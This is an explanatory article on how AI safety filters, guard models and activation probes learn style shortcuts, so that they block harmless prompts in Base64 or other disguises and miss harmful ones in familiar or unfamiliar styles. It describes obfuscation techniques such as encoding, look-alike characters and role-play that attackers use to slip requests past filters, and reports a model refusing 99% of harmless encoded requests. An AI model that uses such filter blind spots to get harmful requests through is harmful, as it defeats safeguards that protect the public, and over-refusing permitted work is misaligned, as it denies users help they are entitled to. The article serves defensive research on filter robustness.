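# Style shortcuts in AI safety filters, and obfuscating both harmful and harmless training prompts to prevent them

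## Safety filters and the examples they learn from

A safety filter, also called a safety classifier or guard model, labels a prompt harmful or harmless, usually before an AI model answers it. Companies that offer language models to the public use these filters to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar projects. To build a filter, developers gather prompts of both kinds, label them, and adjust a model until its labels agree with theirs. How the filter behaves depends heavily on how the harmful examples differ from the harmless ones, and some of those differences may have nothing to do with harm.

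Base64 is a standard way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few signs. Email software uses it for attachments, and it turns "bake a cake" into YmFrZSBhIGNha2U=. Attackers use it in the hope that a filter will miss an encoded dangerous request that the model behind the filter can still decode. If every Base64 prompt in a filter's training examples is an attack, the filter can label all of them correctly by treating the encoding itself as the sign of danger. A filter that does this will also block harmless Base64 prompts, such as an encoded cake recipe.

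Something similar happens in practice. Anthropic warns in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for users of its Claude models, that Base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes can set off filters meant for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A git commit hash is the identifier that programmers' version-control software gives to a saved change, and it carries no message. Anthropic does not give the cause. One possibility is lopsided training data, and another is policy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an earlier filter of the same family that they deliberately trained to block prompts that try to set up coded communication.

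### Where a filter sits

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an openly released filter from Astroware AI, describes the usual arrangement. The filter checks the user's prompt first and returns a verdict. The application may then pass the prompt on, block it, send it to a stronger classifier, ask the user to clarify, or refer it to a human reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), requests blocked by Claude Fable 5's filters go to an older, less capable model. Some filters also check the model's answer as it is generated, but a disguised prompt reaches the input filter first.

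A language model can decline a request without any filter, but developers train that behaviour into the same network that writes the answers. They can retrain a filter, or make it stricter, without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that asked for chemical-weapons information. Adding filters on the input and output reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86%, with only the model's own training as a defence, to below 5%.

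The model's own refusals can go wrong in the same way as the cake filter's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B a hundred harmless requests in plain text, and it refused 10% of them. They then wrote the same requests in look-alike characters, inside a template that labelled the text as encoded, and the model refused 99%. The experiment used no filter, so a user whose encoded text is refused cannot tell from the refusal alone whether it came from a filter or the model.

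### Fine-tuned models and probes

Most filters are themselves language models. The developer takes an existing model, often a small one, and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on labelled prompts until all it does is return a verdict. HaloGuard has versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the filters increased the computation needed for each exchange by 23.7%.

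A probe is much cheaper, because it does not process the text a second time. While a language model works through a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers for every token, that is, every word or piece of a word. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe averages the activations of one layer over all tokens of the prompt and computes

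score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the averaged list of activations, w a list of learned weights of the same length, b a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter filter. Their system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both. A probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned filter, and the decision on that traffic is based on a weighted sum of the two scores. But the guarded model's activations encode a prompt's language and format as well as its content, so the probe's score can depend on all three.

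### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Both kinds of filter learn in much the same way. Each training prompt carries a label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the filter produces a score s between 0 and 1. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −log(s) for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − s) for a harmless one. A harmful prompt with a score of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and the same prompt with a score of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3. Training changes the filter's weights to lower the average penalty over all examples. The penalty depends only on the score and the label, not on the reasons for the label.

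The developer picks a threshold, and the filter flags every prompt that scores above it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions), gives two examples of harmless prompts scored by a simple detector that weighs individual words. A question about why a well-known override phrase is risky in a legal research tool scored 0.717, and a request for help writing instructions that resist such attacks scored 0.850. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, 0.8 flags only the second, and 0.9 lets both through, along with every real attack that scores below 0.9.

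The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that a filter flags as harmful, and the miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that it passes as harmless. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model averages a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5%. However, harmful and borderline prompts are common in such benchmarks and very rare in real traffic.

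Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and a hundred of them are harmful. A filter with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% catches 90 of the harmful prompts and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the prompts it blocks are harmless. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% still leaves about a thousand wrongly blocked prompts a day. The filter also misses ten harmful prompts a day, and an attacker who keeps trying needs to get only one through.

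Developers settle this trade-off in different ways. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype put robustness first and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai; a later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of cybersecurity requests that are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembles an attack only 2. Under those weights, the filter is most likely to wrongly flag people whose legitimate requests look suspicious.

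An average false-alarm rate can hide such people. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. If one harmless prompt in ten thousand contains Base64, blocking every such prompt adds only 0.01 percentage points to a filter's overall rate, so the filter could still easily meet the 0.1% target. The fault would show up only if false alarms on encoded harmless prompts were counted separately.

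### Kinds of obfuscation

A prompt's surface form is how it is expressed (its encoding, language, format, framing and register), as opposed to what it asks for. Obfuscation changes the surface form to disguise a request while keeping its meaning recoverable. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work, and separates encoding from role-play and fictional framing. Both raise the same difficulty for a filter, because either can disguise a harmful request or a harmless one. The table shows common kinds of obfuscation applied to a plainly harmless request.

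| Kind | What changes | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Characters go into another notation, such as Base64, hexadecimal or a letter shift | "bake a cake" becomes "onxr n pnxr" when each letter moves 13 places |
| Look-alike characters | Letters from another alphabet, or special Unicode letters, replace the ordinary ones | "cаke" with a Cyrillic а |
| Misspelling and splitting | Letters drop out, or punctuation breaks up the words | "b.a.k.e a c.a.k.e" |
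| Translation | The request moves into another language | "Wie backe ich einen Kuchen?" |
| Role-play or fiction | A character or a story surrounds the request | "You are a retired baker. Tell your grandchild how to make a sponge cake." |
| Code or data wrapper | The request sits inside JSON (a common data format), XML or a block of code | {"task": "answer", "text": "How do I bake a cake?"} |

People can combine these methods, for instance by encoding a request and then placing it in a story. Whether the meaning can be recovered depends on the model that receives the prompt. All four small models that Zhang and colleagues tested could decode most of the text in look-alike characters, but none could read the Base64 prompts.

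The kinds of obfuscation also differ in how often innocent people use them. Most of the world does not write to chatbots in English, programmers often send JSON, and role-play is popular. Innocent users much less often write a whole question in Base64 or in mixed alphabets.

### Where the two classes come from

Some harmful training prompts come from published collections of attacks, and others from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system at its owner's request. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts write and label theirs. Language models now generate a large share of these prompts. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, and have a model without safety training write requests that cover those topics. They create more prompts by translating and paraphrasing these requests and applying known jailbreak techniques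 to them. They then give a model descriptions of existing jailbreaks and ask it for new ones.

Harmless training examples often come from material collected for another purpose. Kramár and colleagues use random coding and chat traffic from Google's products and datasets for training Gemini, and add a smaller set of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Sharma and colleagues' prototype took its harmless text from datasets of human preferences between answers. Tests also reuse existing material. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures the false alarms of HERALD, a detector that follows a prompt's activations from layer to layer, on seven ordinary datasets, including school mathematics problems, exam questions and coding tasks. HERALD flags none of the mathematics or coding prompts and between 3% and 6% of Alpaca, a set of general instructions. These rates are good for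 ordinary use, but a school mathematics problem resembles no attack in topic or form, so passing it is weak evidence of how HERALD would treat a harmless prompt in an attacker's format.

Harmful and harmless training prompts differ in length, tone, vocabulary, language and format as well as in harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that collected safety datasets reflect the phrasing and labelling habits of their source, and that machine-written prompts tend to be cleaner and more explicit than what real users type. Attackers disguise their requests and people with harmless requests seldom do, so a developer who gathers examples of each will find that nearly all the Base64 prompts are harmful. Base64 can then become a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label without being what makes a prompt harmful. Some developers, including Sharma and colleagues, have trained on transformed examples of both classes.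 Matched obfuscation goes further by applying the same disguises to both classes at the same rates.

Whether a test can reveal the fault depends on where its prompts come from. An in-distribution test uses new prompts from the same sources as the training examples, with the same kinds of obfuscation. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts that differ in some respect, such as length, source or a held-out obfuscation (a kind not used in training). Results on the two can differ widely. A simple averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues trained without long prompts missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts.

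A test set containing only harmful prompts can't show whether a filter wrongly blocks harmless ones, even if the prompts use disguises the filter has never seen. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, test probes and filters on dangerous biology questions under both familiar and held-out transformations, which measures how often they miss disguised harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues likewise apply their list of known jailbreaks only to harmful prompts. A filter that flagged everything in an unusual format would do very well on such tests. To reveal this fault, the test also needs harmless prompts in disguise, such as an encoded cake recipe.

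## How a filter comes to judge style instead of harm

A filter that blocks an encoded cake recipe is probably using a shortcut. A feature of a prompt is a shortcut when it meets three conditions:

1. It predicts the label in the training data.
2. It does not make a prompt harmful.
3. The filter's output depends on it.

Each condition needs its own check. A developer can find out whether Base64 predicts the label by counting how often it occurs in each class. To find out whether Base64 makes a prompt harmful, the developer asks whether the correct label would change if only the encoding changed. It would not, because an encoded cake recipe is still harmless and a decoded request for nerve-agent instructions is still harmful. Counting cannot answer this second question. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows that a feature can correlate with the label even when changing the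 feature would not change the label. To find out whether the filter uses the feature, the developer needs an invariance test, which changes something that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes (*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, 2021).

A lopsided dataset therefore makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that a filter has one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the irrelevant feature. It also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise during data collection. The correlation between Base64 and harm can come from both, since attackers' habits create an imbalance and a red team that writes out every harmful prompt in five encodings increases it.

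Researchers disagree about which features are irrelevant. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strict view that in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry information about the label, so even the link between "amazing" and a favourable film review is spurious. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) objects that the label partly depends on some of these features. The word "poison" is such a feature, because replacing it can make a dangerous request harmless, even though plenty of harmless prompts contain it. Encoding is easier to call irrelevant because it preserves the request, though people can still argue about whether a disguise is evidence of bad intent.

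### Earlier work on annotation artifacts

Language researchers ran into this problem before safety filters were common. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence, which should have made the task impossible. It got 67% right, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. Workers had often written contradictions by just adding a word like "no" or "nobody". Models that read both sentences benefited from the same clues. The best of the three tested scored 93.4% on the examples that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on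 the others.

Developers of filters often have language models write the data, but this does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such artifacts in machine-written sentence pairs too, and signs that different models produce similar ones.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought cases like these together with others from image recognition and medicine. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on new data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ. In its toy example, a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network learned the location, so it did well on new pictures arranged the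 same way but did no better than random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

### What style adds to the score

Let c be a prompt's content and s its surface form. Bayes' rule says that the probability of harm, given both, is proportional to P(harmful) × P(c, s | harmful). Suppose that content and surface form are independent given the label: among harmful prompts, knowing the topic says nothing about the encoding, and the same is true among harmless ones. Then P(c, s | harmful) splits into P(c | harmful) × P(s | harmful). Dividing by the same expression for harmless prompts and taking logarithms gives

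log [P(harmful | c, s) / P(harmless | c, s)]
= log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)]
+ log [P(c | harmful) / P(c | harmless)]
+ log [P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)]

The left side is the log-odds of harm, and the right side is the sum of the prior log-odds, the evidence from content and the evidence from style. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) derives an equivalent formula for biased datasets in general. The style term is the shortcut. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more common a surface form is among harmful prompts than among harmless ones. When the form is equally common in both, the ratio is 1 and the term is zero.

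Take a training set with 10,000 prompts of each kind.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 6,000 | 60 |
| Plain | 4,000 | 9,940 |

Encoding occurs in 60% of the harmful prompts and 0.6% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 100. Of the 6,060 encoded prompts in this set, 6,000 (99%) are harmful. The rule "flag if encoded" ignores content, yet it correctly classifies 6,000 harmful and 9,940 harmless prompts, or 79.7% of the 20,000.

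Suppose an encoded recipe's content is 50 times more typical of harmless prompts than of harmful ones. The classes are equal in size, so the prior odds are 1 and the odds of harm are 100/50, or 2 to 1. A filter that followed the formula would give the recipe a score of 0.67 and block it at a threshold of 0.5.

That score is correct for the training set but wrong once the filter is in public use. In a service that receives a million prompts a day, a hundred of them harmful, the same encoding rates would produce about 60 encoded harmful prompts and 6,000 encoded harmless ones a day. Only about 1% of encoded prompts would be harmful, compared with 99% in the training set. Raising the filter's threshold to account for this difference would also let more harmful plain prompts through.

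Collecting more data in the same way does not help. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who starts from balanced data and, with probability r, discards each example that has both a certain feature and a certain label. Among the remaining examples with that feature, the share with the other label is 1/(2 − r), whatever the size of the dataset. If a collector discarded 99% of encoded harmless prompts, 1/1.01 of the remaining encoded prompts would be harmful, or about 99%, as in the example.

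Independence often fails in practice. Attackers may encode requests about weapons much more often than requests for insults. The style term then becomes log [P(s | c, harmful) / P(s | c, harmless)], which varies by topic. Suppose half of the 10,000 harmful prompts concern weapons, and 90% of those are encoded, compared with 30% of the rest, so the total is still 6,000 encoded prompts. If 0.6% of harmless prompts on every topic are encoded, the likelihood ratio is 150 for weapons and 50 for everything else. Dividing every encoded prompt's odds by 100 would correct too little for weapons and too much for other topics.

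Clark and colleagues found that a correction for shortcuts can overcorrect. They put a token that usually indicated the label in front of sentences from an inference dataset, and added a second marker that showed when the token was reliable. Their simplest correction, which assumes independence, trains the main model together with a small model that sees only the token, so that the main model doesn't have to learn what the token indicates. But where the marker showed that the token was random, the main model treated the token as evidence against the label it indicated, giving that label an average probability of 22.5% instead of the neutral 33%.

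### Why training favours the style cue

The formula describes an ideal calculation that gives content its proper weight. Real training can give style too much weight, for three connected reasons: style is easier to detect than content, encoded content is hard to read, and a filter that has learned the style cue has little left to gain in training from learning to judge content.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, directly tested how the ease of learning a feature affects whether a network uses it. They made 50,000 training images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck, so a network could tell the classes apart by the digit, the photograph, or both. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. To find out which part the networks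 were using, the experimenters replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Random digits left the networks' scores with no relation to the class, while random photographs hardly changed the scores. The networks had not used the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data in which one simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and several complicated ones each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and stopped at about 95%. When the experimenters removed that feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%.

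These networks were trained from scratch, whereas most filters start from a pretrained language model. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the type of classifier matters too. They independently varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. Deeper networks relied on the easy feature more than an optimal classifier would, while linear models showed little of this bias. A simple probe is a linear model, so it may be less likely to overweight an easy cue. But its inputs come from a deep network, and even an optimal classifier uses a cue with a likelihood ratio of 100.

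Reading Base64 is much harder than recognising it. A filter can recognise the format from a long string of letters and digits without spaces, but it has to decode the string to judge the request. None of the four small models that Zhang and colleagues tested could read Base64 prompts, and many filters are small models. If a filter cannot decode a prompt, it gets almost no evidence from the content, so its judgement depends on the style term.

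*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measured how this difficulty affects learning. The network in the study classified sequences of ten numbers. The misleading cue was always the presence of a 2, while the true rule varied. When the rule was that the sequence contained a 1, about 200 counterexamples in 200,000 were enough for the network to drop the cue. When the rule was that the first number equalled the last, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data. Fine-tuned language models showed the same general pattern on sentences. In the 10,000-prompt example, the counterexamples are the 60 encoded harmless prompts, 0.3% of the data. That might be plenty or far too few, depending on how easily the filter reads Base64, but nobody seems to have measured this for filters.

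Getting those 60 prompts right would barely lower the filter's cross-entropy penalty. A filter that scores every prompt 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. Learning only which prompts are encoded lowers it to 0.43. If the filter then learns to judge plain prompts perfectly, while still giving every encoded prompt 0.99, the penalty falls to 0.017, which is the most that learning to read encoded text could still remove. At that point the filter is right on 99.7% of the data but wrong on every encoded harmless prompt.

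*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the mechanism, in which each training example adjusts the filter less as its score approaches its label. An encoded harmful prompt with a score of 0.99 adjusts the filter about a fiftieth as much as it did at 0.5, so the filter now learns very little from the 6,000 prompts that might have taught it to recognise harm in encoded text. The 60 harmless encoded prompts still cause large adjustments. However, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a large model can memorise such exceptions one by one, and it would then still flag the next encoded recipe. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, where the penalty drops once the model picks up one familiar phrase or pattern, even if it has not learned the deeper features.

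More data can change this balance. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. Its length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to correct the rule's errors, which grows with the dataset. In the 10,000-prompt example, correcting the errors from flagging everything encoded takes about 490 bits. Reading Base64 is worth learning only if it adds fewer than about 490 bits to the description of the rule, or fewer than about 4,900 with ten times as much data. It adds fewer bits for a model that can already decode.

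Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits switched rules roughly as this theory predicts. The theory also predicts that, given enough data, a learner will use every cue that improves its predictions, including irrelevant ones. More data may teach a filter to read encoded requests, but the filter would probably still count the encoding as a sign of harm when a request's content is ambiguous.

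A weaker correlation might not produce a shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained AI agents on tasks in which a marker in the prompt was correlated with needing a search tool. When at least 80% of the marked examples needed a search, the agents also searched on marked math problems that did not need one. At 70% or below, they mostly did not. It is unclear whether filters have a similar threshold, but the 99% in the example is far above 80%.

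### False alarms and misses

A style shortcut makes a filter flag harmless prompts written in a suspicious style, like the cook's encoded recipe, and miss harmful prompts written in a style it associates with harmless ones. In the example, 40% of harmful prompts and 99.4% of harmless ones are plain, so plain text has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and counts as evidence of harmlessness. If a plain prompt's content is twice as typical of harmful prompts as of harmless ones, its odds of harm are 2 × 0.4, or about 0.8 to 1. Content alone would have given the prompt a score of 0.67, but its plain style lowers the score to about 0.45, so it passes at a threshold of 0.5.

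The filter can also miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise. A request in a cipher absent from the training data has none of the marks that the filter learned to link with harm, and if the filter cannot read the cipher, it has little other evidence to use. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes made both kinds of error, flagging harmless rewrites of attack prompts and missing harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections.

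Some shortcuts mainly cause filters to miss harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that, in the training data for certain filters that check a model's answers, answers containing refusal wording are almost always labeled harmless. Such a filter could then let through a harmful answer that opens with an apology.

Relying on a cue can also leave a model worse off than if the cue had never existed. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues added a token that matched the correct label 80% of the time. The model scored 86.5% when the token stayed that reliable and 69.4% when it was random. The same model trained with random tokens from the start scored 78.9%, so training with the predictive token made it almost ten points less accurate when it had to rely on the sentences alone.

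Attackers can evade a style shortcut by changing style, but a harmless user whose prompt the filter blocks may not know that the format was the reason.

### Label noise, gaps in coverage and leakage

Three other faults in the data can produce similar errors, and they need different remedies.

Label noise means that some training prompts carry the wrong label. A filter can learn a shortcut even when every label is right, as all 20,000 in the example could be. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts do not make any single example incorrect, and that the problem is how the examples are distributed. Label noise and shortcuts are harder to tell apart when annotators cannot read Base64 and mark every encoded prompt harmful to be safe. The harmless prompts among them then get wrong labels, in a pattern that a filter can learn as a shortcut. Decoding the prompts and labelling them again would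 show how much of the imbalance came from the annotators.

A gap in coverage means that the training data lacks a kind of prompt under both labels. A filter trained on no Welsh prompts, for example, may misjudge them in either direction. If the data does include a style, but mostly under one label, the errors lean towards that label. Geirhos and colleagues make a related point about image networks, which can generalise in ways nobody intended, such as confidently labelling an abstract pattern "guitar". It is harder to tell why Wang and colleagues' probes missed harmful prompts in new collections, which might have covered new topics or might just have lacked the familiar wording. One way to find out would be to rewrite the missed prompts in the style of the training prompts. If the probes then caught them, the original wording had caused the misses.

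Train-test leakage means that test prompts, or near copies of them, were also in the training data, so a filter can score well from memory. Removing the duplicates fixes leakage, but a shortcut also works on entirely new prompts. The difficult case is a source fingerprint, a trace in the text that shows which dataset or generator it came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that datasets of malicious and harmless prompts were trivially easy to tell apart, and that the signs of a prompt's source partly overlapped with the signs of danger. If a developer splits each dataset into a training part and a test part, the two parts share the fingerprint even though they share no prompts. A filter that uses the fingerprint as a shortcut then gets an inflated test score, as it would with leakage. To avoid this, the developer has to test on a dataset that wasn't used in training.

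## Evidence that filters and probes rely on surface cues

Ordinary tests seldom expose a shortcut, so researchers have tried other kinds. Some use prompts from new sources. Others change either a prompt's meaning or its wording, keep the other fixed, and check which change affects the verdict. Most of these studies examine probes, which are quick to train, and they cover four cues: phrasing, individual words, layout and position. None of the studies encodes the prompts, so they provide only indirect evidence about Base64.

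### How far simple counts can get

Wang and colleagues first combined a public collection of harmful prompts with a collection of harmless ones, trained a probe on 80% of the mixture and tested it on the other 20%. The harmless prompts were either factual questions or instructions from Alpaca and a similar collection called Dolly. The probe read the model's last-layer activations at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was above 98% for every model and every pair of collections.

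They then gave the same task to naive Bayes, an old method that uses only counts of n-grams, which are single words and short runs of words. It compares how often each n-gram appears in the two classes and adds up the evidence as if the n-grams were independent. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most pairs of collections.

The harmful and harmless collections differ so much in their words that a classifier can pass this test from vocabulary alone. That does not prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, since a classifier that used meaning would pass too. Word counts also mix shortcuts, such as "how to", with legitimate evidence, such as "bomb". But Wang and colleagues also trained probes on the model's first layer, where it has done almost none of its processing, and these still reached 94% to 98%.

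Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads for its user, such as an email. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications. Their baseline used none of the words in the text, only four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three describing the length of the text.

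They measured performance by AUC (the area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the result doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. In applications that the training data covered, the seven numbers gave an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, and the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so a monitor could do well there without detecting any injection.

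Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, used only four numbers to detect injections hidden in the text that a web-browsing agent reads, and reached an AUC of 1.000. But one of the four was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is always zero without an injection and positive with one, and which no real monitor would have. The probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771 on the same data, so they were not making full use of prompt length. A strong baseline can show that a test is too easy, but researchers need a different experiment to find out what a probe uses.

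### Prompts from new datasets

Wang and colleagues next tested their probes on datasets that were not in the training data. They had trained the probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On the other datasets, the probes missed harmful prompts more often than they flagged harmless ones. Probes on seven language models caught between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and raised false alarms on 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

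These figures depend on a fixed threshold. If every score in a new dataset shifts downwards, a probe can miss nearly all the harmful prompts while still ranking them above the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy a new threshold would have restored. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the best threshold for a new dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, which suggests that such shifts are common.

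That study used the same kind of test on a larger scale, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. The usual procedure, cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together before dividing them, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this until each dataset has been left out once.

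A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This means it scored the harmless item higher in 0.4% of harmful–harmless pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points from the first test to the second.

Some of the loss in tests like these comes from gaps in what the training data covers. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 15.2% or 41.7% of AdvBench, depending on which collection of harmful prompts they were trained on. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* used the same language model and caught 90.8% of AdvBench without having trained on it. Its training data was far more varied and included HarmBench, whose prompts are similar to AdvBench's. Leaving both AdvBench and HarmBench out of training together lowered average detection on the two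 from 71.1% to 44.6%.

The results for emails from the energy company Enron look more like a style shortcut. The probe flagged 0.8% of these emails, which all count as harmless, when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none. Two of the remaining datasets, LLMail and BIPIA, consist almost entirely of injection attacks, many of them inside emails. Without Enron, the email format is probably much more common among the harmful training prompts than among the harmless ones, just as Base64 was in the cake example. The study did not test this explanation.

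The drop in accuracy shows that cross-validation exaggerates performance, but not why, because leaving out a dataset changes topic, style, type of attack and labelling habits all at once. One possible reason is that eleven of the datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source is enough to label it. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on five datasets with a real mixture of both when the dataset was missing from training. On one of them, which is half harmful and half harmless, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

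### Source fingerprints

To test how recognisable the sources are, *When Benchmarks Lie* trained a second classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, so that each feature ideally stands for one recognisable concept.

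A fingerprint in the activations does no harm unless the safety probe uses it. To look for features that it might be using in this way, the study compared the weight of each feature in a probe trained on all the datasets with its weight after each dataset was left out. A feature's retention is

r = min over datasets i of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

A feature whose weight does not depend on any one dataset has a retention near 1. In the study, a feature counts as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

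Low retention is also a looser criterion for a shortcut than the usual definition, which requires the feature to be irrelevant to harm. Six of Llama's flagged features depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to trick a model into revealing a password. A feature that correctly recognised attempts to steal passwords would lose much of its weight without that dataset, so it would count as a shortcut by this criterion.

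Removing all 14 flagged features from the Llama probe lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried similar information. The author therefore does not claim that the flagged features cause the poor results on new datasets.

Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified a prompt's source. The probe's accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Results on individual datasets varied widely, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents that use tools. Removing the directions should have improved accuracy if they contained only misleading information, so they apparently also carry real signs of an attack.

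The study also tested more general corrections, such as giving small datasets more weight or training the network to hide the source. None raised accuracy on new datasets by more than 0.7 points. The study did not test rewriting the prompts.

### Harmless twins of harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether probes rely on surface cues. They asked GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each harmful prompt with harmless words that looked or sounded similar, without changing the grammar or length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and the Alpaca or Dolly dataset, then tested them on the cleaned prompts.

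The probes scored at least 98.6% on the original prompts and between 8% and 37% on the cleaned ones. Every cleaned prompt is supposed to be harmless, so accuracy here means the share that a probe correctly called harmless. The probes flagged the other 63% to 92%. (One caption in the paper could suggest the opposite reading, but the paraphrasing experiment makes sense only with this one.)

For that experiment, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned versions of AdvBench and HarmBench while keeping their meaning. The probes then classified 82.7% to 100% of the reworded prompts as harmless. The Llama probe's false alarm rate on the AdvBench prompts fell from 79.4% to 4.0%. The rewording didn't change how harmless the requests were, so a probe whose output depended only on what was requested would have classified them the same way both times.

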